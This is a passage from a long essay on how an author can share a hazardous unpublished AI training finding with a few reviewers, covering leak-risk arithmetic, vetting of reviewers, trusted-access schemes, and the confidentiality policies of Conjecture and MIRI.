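| 7 | 1.5% | 7.2% | 27.6% |
| 9 | 0.7% | 8.4% | 34.1% |

If reviewers are very reliable, a panel of five is best and more than halves the danger. If they are only slightly less reliable, a panel of three does no better than the author alone, and a panel of five does worse.

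These figures are based on a leak doing as much harm as publication, but a leak often does less because a rumour reaches fewer people than a paper and may leave out the code. If a leak did a third as much harm on average, a panel of five at 95 percent reliability would cut the expected harm from 16 percent of the harm from publication to about 9 percent.

The table also leaves out the possibility that the trick is good for the world. In that case, a panel helps by making it less likely that the author wrongly withholds it. Suppose the author thinks that harm (−1) and benefit (+1) are equally likely in the model but wants to give one kind of mistake more weight, and that a leak of a good finding does no harm. The best panel then depends on how the harm from a dangerous finding getting out compares with the benefit lost by withholding a good one.

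| Harm compared with lost benefit | Best panel, reviewers 99% reliable | Best panel, reviewers 95% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth as large | 13 people | 9 people |
| Equal | 7 people | 3 people |
| Ten times as large | 5 people | Tell nobody and withhold |
| A hundred times as large | Tell nobody and withhold | Tell nobody and withhold |

The panel shrinks as the stakes rise because extra votes soon stop reducing the error by much, while each new reviewer adds nearly as much leak risk as the last. The calculation assumes majority rule throughout. When the possible harm is much greater than the benefit, a panel should also require more than a bare majority before publishing, and an author working alone should require stronger evidence of safety. These stricter standards make silence less attractive in the middle rows, but they cannot remove the risk of a leak.

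### Where the assumptions fail

The 3 percent error rate holds only if reviewers make mistakes independently. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) wrote that real voters notoriously violate this assumption. In *Jury Theorems* (2016), they argued that voters' independence is in basic tension with their competence. In AI safety, the people best able to judge a training trick have often read the same papers and worked with the same colleagues, so they may all overlook the same thing.

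If all five panel members share a single judgement, right or wrong, half the time and judge independently the other half, the error rate is about 9 percent. If they always share a judgement, it goes back to 16 percent, and the four extra reviewers increase the risk of a leak without improving accuracy. *Impact of correlated information on pioneering decisions* found that, in a model of people who decide at different speeds, a majority of the earliest deciders could even be less accurate than one person chosen at random when their information was modestly correlated. An author should therefore be wary of acting on the first few replies.

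Choosing reviewers who think differently may help more than adding reviewers. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* averaged people's numerical estimates in groups of different sizes. When everyone used analytical thinking, the average error fell from 31.6 for one person to 28.1 for five and 27.2 for thirty, so most of the gain came from the first few people. Two people, one thinking analytically and the other intuitively, had an average error of 24.8. The confidence intervals overlap widely, and estimating a quantity differs from judging a danger. Still, the result supports choosing, for example, one machine learning engineer and one specialist in misuse over two engineers from the same laboratory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* notes that in some later versions of Condorcet's theorem, the best group size is limited and may be small.

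Leaks aren't independent either. Two reviewers might use the same insecure folder, or one might talk because another already has. This matters less than it seems if the individual reliabilities are right, because the chance of at least one leak is never more than the sum of the individual risks or less than the largest of them. For four reviewers who are each 99 percent reliable, that chance is between 1 and 4 percent. If each is 95 percent reliable, it is between 5 and 20 percent. The formula that assumes independence gives results near the top of both ranges, so it can understate the risk only slightly.

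The guess about reliability is a much bigger problem, because the five-person panel is worth having at 99 percent but not at 95. No author can tell those figures apart by intuition, and vetting can only narrow the range. An author who is unsure should use the lower figure in the calculation.

### Consulting people one at a time or in part

An author can get the accuracy of a five-person vote without always telling four reviewers, because once three people agree, the other two can't change the result. If the author consults reviewers one at a time and stops when either side has three votes, counting the author's own, two reviewers will be enough about 60 percent of the time, and the average is about two and a half. The error rate stays at 3 percent. With reviewers who are 95 percent reliable, the chance of a leak falls from 19 to 12 percent, and the total chance that a harmful trick gets out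 falls from 21 to about 15 percent, slightly lower than if the author decided alone. With reviewers who are 99 percent reliable, the chance of a leak falls from 4 to 2.5 percent.

The saving could be larger for the training trick, because the first reviewer may find a bug or recognise the method from an old paper, and then nobody else needs to hear about it. But later reviewers should not learn what earlier ones thought. *Agents seeking long-term access to the wisdom of the crowd* explains that people who decide in sequence no longer decide independently, and that wanting to agree with the group tends to make the majority even less accurate. Consulting people in turn also takes longer, so those who already know have more time to tell others.

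Another way to reduce the risk is to show each reviewer only the part they need for their task, which is known as the need-to-know rule. For example, a finding might be harmful only to someone who has both halves of it, and four reviewers could be split so that two see each half. If each reviewer is 95 percent likely not to leak, the chance that both halves leak is about 1 percent if leaks are independent, compared with a 19 percent chance of a leak when all four see everything. It is risky to assume independence, because a single event, such as a break-in to the author's account, could expose both halves, and the risk could then be as high as 10 percent. Each half also gets only two critics, and only the author can check how the halves fit together.

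The training trick is too short to divide neatly, but the author can separate some of the questions about it. One reviewer could check whether test questions had slipped into the training data without learning how the training worked. Another could judge how dangerous a large, cheap gain in capability would be without seeing any code, though they would learn that such a gain might exist. Only someone looking for a bug in the method would need the full description, and the author could wait to contact that person until the other checks had failed to explain the result.

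## Choosing and vetting reviewers

A panel reduces the danger only if its members are reliable enough, so an author should worry more about who the reviewers are than how many there are. Nobody can measure a stranger's reliability directly, but an author can break it into parts and check each one. Data archives and AI companies do something like this when strangers ask for access to dangerous material.

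### Five parts of trust

A reviewer can let an author down in at least five ways, and strength in one respect doesn't make up for weakness in another.

| Part of trust | What can happen without it | How an author might check |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The reviewer misses the bug or takes an old method for a new one | Read the person's work, and ask what they think of a public paper on a similar subject |
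| Discretion | The reviewer tells a colleague or drops hints | Ask people who have shown them drafts, and notice whether they pass on other people's secrets |
| Freedom from conflicting interests | The reviewer or their employer gains by using the finding | Ask about employers, clients, investments and any contract that gives an employer rights to their ideas |
| Secure habits | Somebody else reads the finding on the reviewer's laptop or account | Ask which devices and accounts they would use and who else can open them |
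| Independence from the author | The reviewer shares the author's mistakes or avoids giving bad news | Look for joint projects, shared funding and friendship |

Suppose a researcher who has found the training trick approaches a senior engineer at a large AI company. She has run hundreds of training experiments, has never leaked anything, keeps her laptop secure and has never met the researcher. Her only weakness as a reviewer is a conflict of interest, because her employer would profit from the trick. Her discretion doesn't help much, since she could propose a similar experiment at work a month later without mentioning the source, perhaps having forgotten it herself. Her contract might even require her to report useful ideas. The researcher could still ask her a narrower question that doesn't reveal the method, such as whether a set of test scores looks suspicious.

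Discretion, secure habits and freedom from conflicting interests all affect whether a finding gets out. If a reviewer has a 98 percent chance of being sound in each respect, and the three are statistically independent, the chance of being sound in all three is 0.98³, or about 94 percent. Under the assumptions used earlier for the training trick, an author with two such reviewers would let a harmful trick out about 17 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for an author who told nobody. Competence and independence affect how useful a reviewer's opinion is. An author who consults a reviewer lacking them risks a leak for very little benefit, even if the reviewer keeps the secret.

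Discretion is the hardest quality to check in a reviewer, since even a long clean record is weak evidence. Someone with a 99 percent chance of keeping any one secret has about an 82 percent chance of keeping 20 in a row, but someone with a 95 percent chance of keeping each one still has about a 36 percent chance. People who give references also know only about the leaks that were discovered.

### Where authors find reviewers

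Most authors start with people they know. Alignment researchers have long shared private documents among acquaintances, which works well on a small scale. Knowing someone for years is a better guide to their discretion than any form. But friends are often poor at giving bad news, and they tend to have read the same things as the author.

An author can also ask an acquaintance to recommend someone. A good reference can answer specific questions, such as whether the candidate has ever kept something confidential when talking about it would have benefited them. A former supervisor may know a lot about a candidate's competence but nothing about their investments, so one reference rarely covers everything the author needs to know. The author must also describe the kind of reviewer they need without revealing the finding.

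A public list of willing reviewers would help people who don't know anyone to ask. On a forum in September 2020, an alignment researcher called for shared guidelines about what the field should withhold. One person replied that the wider machine learning community should help write them, since they would affect its work. The researcher answered that this was exactly the community that information had to be kept from. Another participant suggested a less ambitious step, a web page of resources that would include a list of trusted people who openly offer to discuss ideas and give feedback in confidence. They expected the page to be helpful, uncontroversial and feasible.

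Two years later, an independent researcher who had asked around the field knew of no organised system for sharing private work, and wondered about setting up a registry of people willing to answer occasional questions. No such list seems to be in general use today. One difficulty is that attackers looking for secrets could use a public list to choose whose accounts to target.

Biosecurity, which aims to prevent deliberate or accidental disease outbreaks, has come closer to a solution. A forum essay about the field's working habits proposed an infohazard hotline that would let newcomers text a trusted person at any time to ask whether a topic was hazardous and where, if anywhere, to discuss it. It also proposed a written manual and a secure forum with controlled membership.

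The hotline was only a suggestion, but some experts offered to advise people individually. When a forum user asked how to disclose a newly discovered risk, a member of the biosecurity team at Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered to help with general questions and specific concerns. People could reach the team member through a short form, anonymously if they wished. The team member asked them to leave sensitive details out of the form and offered to arrange a phone call or another more secure way to talk. A biosecurity specialist made a similar offer, and expected that colleagues would much rather be bothered with a mistaken worry than have a serious hazard spread because someone was too nervous to write.

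Leaving the details out of the first message protects both sides, because an expert who is too busy or has a conflict of interest can decline without learning the secret. AI safety authors can do the same even when nobody has publicly offered to review findings, although a biosecurity team may not be able to judge a training technique.

Funders' staff know many people in a field and are used to handling confidential applications. They are less suitable as the only reviewers of work they pay for, because they may want it to succeed and a grantee may be reluctant to admit to them that a project has gone wrong.

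### A private research hub

In the 2022 forum post that contains the training-trick example, the independent researcher who wondered about a registry had already proposed a larger project, a hub for alignment research that was not obviously safe to publish. Anyone could submit work, whether or not they belonged to an organisation. Permissions would control who could read what, and would not depend only on seniority, since a company might share something with a nonprofit but not with a rival's employees. People with wider access would read submissions and guide newcomers who had no reading permissions.

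The proposal treats elaborate defences against kidnapping or burglary as unnecessary for the hub, which is not meant for the most dangerous secrets. A company that wanted the hub's contents could more easily offer a senior member a large salary. This is a good reason to check reviewers' interests as carefully as the security of their computers.

The author then asked about a dozen people in the field about the idea. They generally thought it might be useful if it were widely adopted, but it did not solve a problem any of them had. The author came to expect that people at large organisations would submit only what they were already willing to publish. Nobody was enthusiastic about coordinating, so the hub would have had to pay well-informed, highly trusted people to manage other people's research instead of doing their own. The author concluded that an important gap remained but that this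 proposal did not fill it well.

Another forum user, who had posted a variation on the idea, disagreed. He thought the field as a whole was poor at sharing what it knew, so asking individuals about their own problems was the wrong test. He proposed a single private space, like a laboratory's internal documents and chat channels, where members could read everything. One or more safety laboratories would run it. Members would sign agreements on confidentiality, competing work and publication, but would receive no salary and report to nobody. He could not imagine it going unused, since at least three people had been frustrated enough to write forum posts about the problem and another had complained to him privately.

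His design removes most of the coordinators because nobody has to carry ideas between people with different permissions. But it also drops the need-to-know rule, so every new member can leak everything, which is why Conjecture would not share secrets with its whole staff. Three frustrated writers are evidence that people want somewhere to talk, but weaker evidence that busy experts would review their posts. He acknowledged that academics might not join because they need to publish, and that some of the remaining independent researchers might not be strong enough to contribute much.

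The original proposer thought the simpler version was more practical but wanted to know who would vet the members. The space could accept anyone who had passed a particular grant fund's checks, but it would then inherit every mistake the fund made. It could also do its own checks, rely on personal references, or admit people who had written good forum posts. Whichever method it used, the proposer expected that members could share only fairly low-risk material. Neither version would have been a safe place to share the training trick.

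### How IBBIS vets strangers

A group of scientists has since built a working system for one sensitive finding in biology. In late 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft discovered that freely available AI tools could redesign toxic proteins, such as ricin, to evade the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders. Two manufacturers tested thousands of the redesigned versions, and their software missed them.

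At first the team relied on personal connections. Horvitz recalled in a Microsoft Research podcast that they quietly showed a paper on the discovery to a few trusted contacts, including some in government. He already worked with the White House's science office, which put him in touch with its biosecurity leads, and the chief executive of one DNA manufacturer quickly introduced him to the company's head of biosecurity. Few independent researchers could expect a similar reception. The group then worked in confidence for ten months on better screening methods, and told manufacturers around the world about the flaw only once fixes were ready.

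Before *Science* published the work in October 2025, its peer reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details that the team had left out. The team arranged for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, to control access to them. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and an expert committee reviews each request. Approved applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms before they receive anything.

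Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS explained in the podcast that the team had sorted the restricted material by how much each part would add to what someone who wanted to do harm could already do with public tools. The first tier contains the redesigned protein sequences. The second adds information about which sequences the screening software caught, and the third contains the code that produced the sequences. Judging material by its added risk also allowed the team to publish a good deal that it had left out of an earlier version of the paper.

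IBBIS expects to approve most applicants. Alexanian said the committee looks for reasons to exclude people rather than reasons to admit them. Applicants without a recognised institution can explain why. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons, and they can dispute them. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the scheme running. The rules allow for releasing material once the risk has passed and for handing it to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes.

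Authors who expect to release sensitive material to many strangers over many years could copy much of this scheme. It is less useful for finding the first few reviewers, because by the time IBBIS accepted applications, the discovery was public, the main fixes were in place and the paper had been through peer review. Alexanian was still calling the scheme a pilot in October 2025.

### Trusted-access programmes at AI companies

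AI companies now vet outsiders on a larger scale, mainly to decide who may use their models for work that criminals could also do. For example, Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work because the same skills help defenders find flaws and attackers exploit them. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers of access for security professionals who need fewer restrictions.

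Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets stricter checks for more dangerous work. The lowest tier covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software, and the company aims to decide on applications within two days. The middle tier covers authorised attacks on an organisation's systems to test its defences. It is open only to organisations, which must confirm that they carry out background checks and control the devices their staff use. The highest tier covers tests of systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. At most 75 people in an organisation can have middle-tier access, and at most 25 can have highest-tier access.

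OpenAI has a comparable scheme for biology. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* (May 2026), it offered GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, to vetted developers and US government partners. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reported that academic, nonprofit, government-affiliated and smaller teams could apply if their projects clearly aimed to benefit the public.

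These companies are deciding whether to trust someone with a model, and they can monitor how people use it and cut off anyone who misuses it. An author who tells a reviewer about a secret training trick cannot take that knowledge back. Membership of such a programme shows at most that a company has checked who someone is and found their stated work plausible, so an author should not treat it as proof of discretion.

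### The steps of formal vetting

Most formal vetting schemes follow a similar order. ImmPort, an archive of immunology data, sends requests for its restricted studies to a government repository. The repository verifies the applicant's identity, reviews the request, has the applicant sign an agreement and only then provides a secure download. An author vetting a reviewer for an unpublished finding can adapt these steps and also check for conflicts of interest.

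1. **Identity.** Anthropic asks individuals for a physical passport or other official photo ID, and may ask for a live selfie. A private author can hold a video call and write to the address on an institution's website, not one that arrived in an unexpected message. This catches impostors but reveals nothing about the character of the real person.
2. **Affiliation.** The author confirms where the reviewer works using a source that the reviewer doesn't control. Anthropic prefers public registries and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.
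3. **Purpose.** Applicants to IBBIS explain what they want to do with the data. In a private review the author sets the purpose, such as finding out whether a result comes from a bug, and shows the reviewer only what that task requires.
4. **Conflicts of interest.** The author asks who pays the reviewer, who might profit from the finding and whether an employer could claim what the reviewer learns. Biosecurity schemes mainly look for people with no legitimate reason to want the material. With a capabilities finding, the likeliest misuser is a legitimate company with an excellent reason.
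5. **Agreement.** The reviewer accepts the terms before seeing anything sensitive. These can be severe: customers in a cybersecurity access programme run by OpenAI must cover the company's costs if their misuse of access leads to claims by others, and the usual limits on their liability don't apply. A promise of that kind means less from an individual with no money to pay.
6. **Logging.** The author keeps an access list, which is a written record of everyone who knows the secret, with what each person saw and when. The US National Institutes of Health does this more formally. Its guidebook for restricted data repositories has separate standards for logging and for proving identity, as the NIH sets out. A log can't prevent a leak, but it helps the author work out where one started and whom to warn.

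Governments can check things that a private author cannot, such as criminal records and foreign contacts. Some participants at the expert workshop summarised in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* wanted the amount of detail people receive about a threat to depend on their security clearance or legal mandate. A clearance is a government's decision that someone may see classified information, while a mandate is a legal duty to deal with the problem. Using these criteria would spare authors from judging character themselves. But neither ensures that someone can find a bug in training code, and many capable independent researchers cannot get either.

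The participants also thought that an organisation that has provided services to a developer should not later audit that developer's model. For private review, this suggests that at least one reviewer should not be a mentor, paid adviser or co-author. Navaie's committee includes an independent safety reviewer as a similar safeguard.

### What vetting costs

Careful vetting takes time from the people who are hardest to replace. Participants in the workshop noted that few experts know both a dangerous field, such as biology, and enough about AI. The forum essay that proposed the biosecurity hotline described Open Philanthropy's staff as chronically short of time, so newcomers could not talk to them individually to learn how they judged hazards. Even Anthropic, which has far more money than a volunteer panel, has taken longer than its two-week target to review applications for the middle tier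 because of high demand. An author who asks one famous expert to review everything may wait a long time and then get a rushed review.

Formal rules also tend to exclude newcomers, because institutions are easier to check than individuals. FITBIR, a US archive of research on brain injuries, accepts requests only from permanent staff at about the level of a tenure-track professor or senior researcher, and its *Access Data* specifically bars postdoctoral fellows, trainees and laboratory technicians from applying. A senior person is easier to hold responsible and has more to lose, but a postdoctoral fellow may be the one who knows how the code works. Anthropic lets independent researchers apply for its lowest tier but not for the others, however skilled they are.

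IBBIS handles this better by letting applicants explain why they have no affiliation. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, which drew on interviews with more than 20 experts, recommends balancing security against fair access and matching the checks to each tool's risk. By the same reasoning, a private author with a modest finding needs only a reference and a conversation, while the training trick justifies every step on the list.

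A small circle of approved reviewers can also develop shared blind spots. In the biosecurity essay, a researcher complained that junior people fixated on a few approved ideas, such as protective equipment and ultraviolet light for disinfecting air, and neglected other promising defences. The essay attributed this to deference to senior people whose reasoning nobody else could examine. This is one person's account of one community, and a senior grant-maker replied that information hazards were only one of several causes of the field's opacity. But the same could plausibly happen wherever the same few people decide both who is trustworthy and which ideas are sound. Reviewers would then be more likely to make the same mistakes, which would remove much of the benefit of a majority vote.

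An author can limit the problem by finding reviewers through different routes. If a funder recommends one reviewer, a university contact might suggest another. The author can also choose someone who has publicly disagreed with the first reviewer about AI risk, as long as they are equally discreet.

### What an unconnected researcher can do

A researcher who knows nobody in the field has to earn trust gradually. The safest way is to do work in public on topics that are harmless or already well known. This gives potential reviewers a reason to reply and shows the researcher which of them give useful criticism. Training programmes such as AI Safety Camp and MATS put newcomers in touch with experienced researchers, which can lead to longer working relationships. Grant recipients can also ask their funder's staff to suggest a reviewer.

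None of this helps someone who has already found the training trick and has no time to build a reputation. According to the private hub proposal, plenty of people would answer a message that was polite, not too pushy and didn't ask too much. It advises newcomers to ask busy people rather than assume they will decline. A suitable first message might read: "I have an unpublished result about training methods that may be unsafe to describe by email. Could you review it in confidence, or suggest someone with no ties to an AI company who could?" The message should link to the researcher's earlier work and say roughly how many hours the review would take. It should not mention the size of the gain, because that would make people curious and reveal part of the secret.

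The researcher should send such messages to only one or two people at a time, because everyone who receives a message about an unpublished training result learns that the result exists, even if they don't learn what it is. If someone agrees, the researcher can vet them while discussing something harmless, such as a failed experiment from the same project. This will show whether the person is competent and candid, but not whether they can keep a secret worth money.

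For the training trick, a good first reviewer might be a university scientist who studies flawed tests of AI models and has no consulting contracts with AI companies. If the result holds up after this reviewer checks for leaked test questions, the researcher will need someone who can read the code. The researcher can ask the first reviewer for a recommendation and also look elsewhere. If every available candidate works for a company that could use the trick, it is better to withhold the code and continue with the narrower checks than to rush to accept the least bad candidate.

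## Rules for keeping a shared finding confidential

Suppose a university scientist agrees to check the training trick. If the author only asks her to "keep this to yourself", she has to guess whether she may let a doctoral student run the code, tell her head of department why she is busy, or continue a similar project of her own. Accidental leaks are more likely when nobody has explained what is off limits. Conjecture and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have published their confidentiality rules for staff. An author can borrow from these rules, though parts of them make sense only inside an organisation.

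### Conjecture's levels and procedures

Conjecture applied its 2022 policy to employees, interns and collaborators, and gave every internal project one of three levels.

| Level | Who may know | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Only people named on a written list, who may include outsiders | Members discuss the project only with one another |
| Private | Members of named groups, such as the staff of two organisations | Nobody writes about it on forums or in papers |
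| Public | Anyone | Staff assume that they can never take it back |

The company preferred to classify whole projects or code repositories because single ideas are very hard to track. This made some harmless material secret, but it gave staff fewer secrets to remember. Staff were to use the private level sparingly, since nobody could keep an exact record of who had heard what within a loosely defined group.

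Each secret or private project had a document that listed who had access and, separately, who had left but still knew the secret. The document also listed "whitelisted" facts, which members could tell a wider group. Everyone who knew the secret had to approve each of these facts in writing, and everything else about the project stayed secret. Conjecture acknowledged that the document was itself a minor security risk.

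For the training trick, the whitelist might contain only the fact that the scientist is reviewing an unpublished paper in confidence. She could then explain her workload without improvising. A forum reader of the policy similarly suggested a set of approved statements that staff could rehearse, so they would not have to work out on the spot what an answer might reveal.

Any member could propose telling someone new. The proposer first spoke to the project lead, then told all the other members, who could object. If anyone did, an "infohazard coordinator" with access to every project decided. Conjecture gave this job to its chief executive, Connor Leahy. He could also veto someone everyone else had accepted, but was supposed to do so only if he had private information against the person. Another forum reader worried that a busy coordinator would slow everything down and that teams would get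 useful advice months late. In a private review, the author has to do this job and should ask the existing reviewers before adding another, since one of them may know of a past leak by that person.

By default, Conjecture's staff were to share secrets by talking and avoid writing them down where possible. The company accepted that writing is more helpful but pointed out that it leaves traces, often without anyone noticing. Google Docs, for example, keeps deleted passages in a file's editing history, so Conjecture advised sharing view-only copies with named people. The rule about talking suits a discussion of how dangerous the training trick might be, but a reviewer searching for bugs has to read the code.

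At Conjecture, a project could move from secret to private only if all its members and the coordinator agreed. Conjecture also wanted trusted outsiders to give their approval before publication, and was considering Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, all well known in alignment research. Outside approval is a sensible check on a team that has grown attached to its own work. Requiring every member to agree as well is harder to defend, because giving so many people a veto will often stop a good finding from being shared.

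Conjecture asked staff to sign nondisclosure agreements and promised to dismiss anyone, including senior leaders, who leaked on purpose. It treated honest mistakes leniently because it wanted to hear about them quickly. Staff who accidentally disclosed something were to tell the project lead and the coordinator before going back to the people who had heard it. An author should ask reviewers to promise to report their own accidental disclosures quickly, so that the author has a chance to limit the damage.

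The company also expected stressed or isolated people to leak more. It considered telling a trusted friend the outline of a secret project, so that the person working on it had someone to talk to. A lone reviewer may feel similar strain. Once all the reviewers have given their opinions separately, the author can introduce them to each other.

### Whether anyone still uses the policy

Conjecture published the policy partly to encourage other organisations to write their own. According to a later forum critique of Conjecture, the company said that many had been supportive in conversation but none had publicly committed to anything similar. Anthropic has described a formal review procedure for difficult cases but has made less of it public than Conjecture has of its policy.

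The same critics doubted that the policy would restrain Conjecture. As far as they knew, it had no legal force, so the company's leaders could change it whenever they liked. Leahy had previously co-founded EleutherAI, a group that built language models in the open, and the critics thought someone who had moved so far towards secrecy might move back. The nondisclosure agreements would not have prevented this, because an employer can release its staff from promises they made to it.

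Another version on Conjecture's website, *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), has nearly the same rules but doesn't name any possible outside approvers. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down, so the policy will probably have little further use as a company rulebook. But people who learned secrets under it still know them, and the policy has no expiry date and no procedure for releasing people from their obligations if the company closes. An author who works alone should also plan for their project ending, since an independent project can end much more suddenly than a company.

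### MIRI's nondisclosure by default

MIRI had gone further in 2018 by making secrecy the default for most of its research. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent organisation to stop publishing all of its findings. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the step would at least generate data about the consequences.

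In *2018 update our new research directions*, Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, explained the decision to keep most results inside the institute unless staff explicitly chose to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI was working on what it called deconfusion, which means developing concepts clear enough to think about a subject without talking nonsense. Its researchers thought nobody yet understood words like "optimization" well enough to aim a powerful AI system at a chosen task.

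Soares could not tell whether better concepts would also help people build more capable systems. A new alignment insight might resemble interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors in calculations. This makes results more trustworthy but doesn't make computers faster, so an insight of that kind would be safe to publish. Or it might resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to the discovery of methods that can. It might take many years to learn which of the two an insight resembled, so he thought delay was warranted.

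Soares also argued that secrecy helped researchers think. Those who expected to publish had been holding back from ideas whose consequences they had not yet examined, which may have cut them off from most of the insights they were looking for. When MIRI set up closed rooms and retreats where everyone knew nothing would be shared, people reported thinking more freely. Under the new policy, they could discuss an idea with colleagues first and worry about its safety only before telling outsiders. The evidence for this benefit is suggestive at best, because it comes from the researchers' own reports, including Soares's.

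His other reasons had little to do with danger. MIRI was in a hurry, writing for outsiders took time, and he thought half-formed ideas were of little use to them. An author who borrows MIRI's policy because of a hazard is borrowing a policy that was justified partly by convenience.

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get feedback from visitors and outside scholars, and show donors that its work deserved support. It would also help other researchers less, and might waste effort if they made the same discoveries independently. Even so, he expected the policy to speed up MIRI's own work considerably.

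### What people said about working under it

MIRI did not apply the default to everyone. A researcher who joined after an internship at OpenAI discussed the policy with the institute and announced that his work would remain public by default. A defender of the policy said that if everyone on a project thought their work should obviously be public, they could release it without much bureaucracy. The defender saw the policy as a way to protect researchers from pressure to publish too early.

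The most detailed account of the drawbacks of secrecy comes from a researcher on a small team that worked with Soares. The team had kept its work private for fear that his way of thinking, if it spread through the alignment community, might eventually help OpenAI build more capable systems. The researcher later decided that the team had not had enough evidence for this and should have shared more. The researcher now gave a 15 percent chance that the way of thinking was useful for capabilities. The chance that it would then spread was 15 percent if the team was careful and 50 percent if it talked to many people. Multiplied together, these give a danger of about 2 to 7.5 percent. The researcher would earlier have put the chance of usefulness at 45 percent, which triples the danger. All these numbers were guesses, and the researcher admitted that it was hard to tell a 10 percent chance from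 a 1 percent chance in such cases.

Soares replied that he might have ideas that could speed up capabilities, but he was not confident that he did. He also said that the team members owed their duty of privacy to their colleague Vivek and Vivek's judgement, not to him. He had tried to explain this to the whole team but may not have succeeded, in which case people were keeping secrets without knowing who could decide to release them.

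People disagreed about how much harm such rules did. One participant had heard that MIRI's norms were "fairly paralyzing" for some people, but thought they were fair because anyone who disliked them could choose not to work with Soares. A former MIRI researcher objected to a rule that colleagues should not ask what the others were working on. The researcher thought it would have been enough to let people say they had a secret project without saying what it was, which Conjecture's policy later allowed. Others replied that military contractors live with much stricter rules, and that some staff might find it simpler to say nothing than to keep track of what they could say.

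MIRI has since put much of its effort into public work, including a technical governance team and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Around the end of 2025, a forum user complained that MIRI's secrecy made it hard for ordinary donors to judge the organization. An employee, giving a personal opinion, replied that MIRI had made its research closed by default years earlier because it feared speeding up AI, but that people now exaggerated how much of its secrecy this explained. MIRI also published few details because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one. The employee called a large research push in 2020 and 2021 the right bet, though it had produced "essentially" nothing.

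It would be unfair to blame secrecy for that failure, since speculative projects often fail without it. But the policy's supporters have no visible success either, and outsiders can't check whether the work sped up as predicted. For an author working alone, the useful part of MIRI's policy is the freedom to discuss an idea before deciding whether to publish it, though without colleagues this means talking to outsiders.

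### Ruthenis's rule

Organisations can dismiss staff who break their rules. Thane Ruthenis proposed a rule for people who lack that power over one another. The rule is that they should not pass on information that the person who told them considers an exfohazard, even if they think that person is wrong.

An ordinary promise of secrecy may not be enough, because people treat a personal secret as belonging to the person who confided it but may see a dangerous idea as a question of fact. A reviewer who concludes that the training trick is harmless could feel free to post a refutation of the author's fears. Ruthenis argued that, among the many views of AI risk, the correct one probably looks unconvincing to nearly everyone who doesn't hold it. If people repeat whatever they find harmless, the researcher who is right will either see dangerous ideas spread or stop telling anyone about them.

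Ruthenis added an exception to the rule for anything you already knew or later discover through your own research. Without it, the rule taken literally would let a stranger forbid you to mention something as familiar as birds by declaring them an exfohazard. The aim is that hearing a secret should not make you more likely to spread it.

A forum reader thought the rule still let anyone silence anyone. The reader asked whether everyone who heard Alice describe her research would have to keep quiet if Bob, who had nothing to do with it, considered it dangerous. Ruthenis confirmed that they would not, because Alice told them about the research and so only her opinion counts. The reader accepted this version and restated it as a time limit, under which people must not share what they were told until the date they would have learned it anyway. Someone who would have found the idea a week later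 would have to keep quiet for only a week.

That reply deals with Bob, but Alice can still restrict people by telling them things they never asked to hear. If she describes an idea that a listener would have reached in a year, the listener loses a year. Alice can avoid this by asking before she tells. Someone who receives a secret without warning has a much weaker duty to protect it, although spreading something dangerous would still be reckless.

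### A reviewer who already had half the idea

Suppose the training trick has two parts, an unusual order for the training examples and a change to how the model is updated after each one. The second reviewer, an engineer, has been experimenting with the order for months but has never thought of changing the update.

Under Ruthenis's rule, she may keep discussing the order of examples because she already knew about it, but she may not mention the other change or that the two work well together. It is less obvious what she should do about her own project. Before the review, the order of examples was one of several things she was trying, and she had no sign that it mattered. Now she knows it does, and if she drops her other experiments or tells colleagues that this one is promising, she reveals part of the secret without describing any of it.

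She may also arrive at the second ingredient six months later and sincerely believe that she found it herself. Ruthenis acknowledged that knowing a secret can half-consciously steer a person's research until they rediscover it and think the exception applies. The time-based version has a similar problem, because she would have to estimate when she would have found the idea alone, and she benefits from choosing an early date.

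An agreement can't make the engineer forget the finding, but some precautions help. Before sharing it, the author can tell her only that it concerns training methods, so that she can write a dated summary of her own related ideas and plans. She keeps the summary sealed unless a dispute arises. It will show that she already had the first ingredient and had not written down the second. The author can then add the order of examples to the list of things she may discuss freely, and she can continue her planned experiments in their original order. If she wants to try the combination, or anything close to it, she asks the author first.

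A stricter author might ask the reviewer to stay out of the research area for six months. This gives more protection, but few people would give up their main line of work for an unpaid favour, and a court might refuse to enforce such a promise. It is usually better to give the code to someone whose own research is less closely related, even if that person takes longer to understand it.

### Nondisclosure agreements between individuals

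A nondisclosure agreement is a contract in which someone promises to keep specified information secret. Companies use them routinely, and two private individuals can also sign one. The most reliable benefit is that both sides have to discuss what the secret is and what the reviewer may do with it before they sign. The signed document also settles later arguments about what the reviewer promised.

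The agreement is much weaker as a threat. The author would have to prove who leaked, which is difficult when several people knew. Courts usually award money for the losses of the person who sues, but a leak of the training trick would mostly harm the public, and the author may have lost nothing that a court can put a price on. A judge can order someone not to disclose a secret, but only if the author learns of the danger in time. Lawsuits are also expensive, harder when the two people live in different countries, and can draw attention to the secret.

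The agreement also binds only the people who sign it. If the reviewer tells a colleague, the author may have a claim against the reviewer but often has none against the colleague, and can't undo the disclosure. Nondisclosure agreements normally exclude information that the reviewer already had, developed independently or could have found publicly. This exclusion closely resembles Ruthenis's exception and is just as hard to apply to the engineer.
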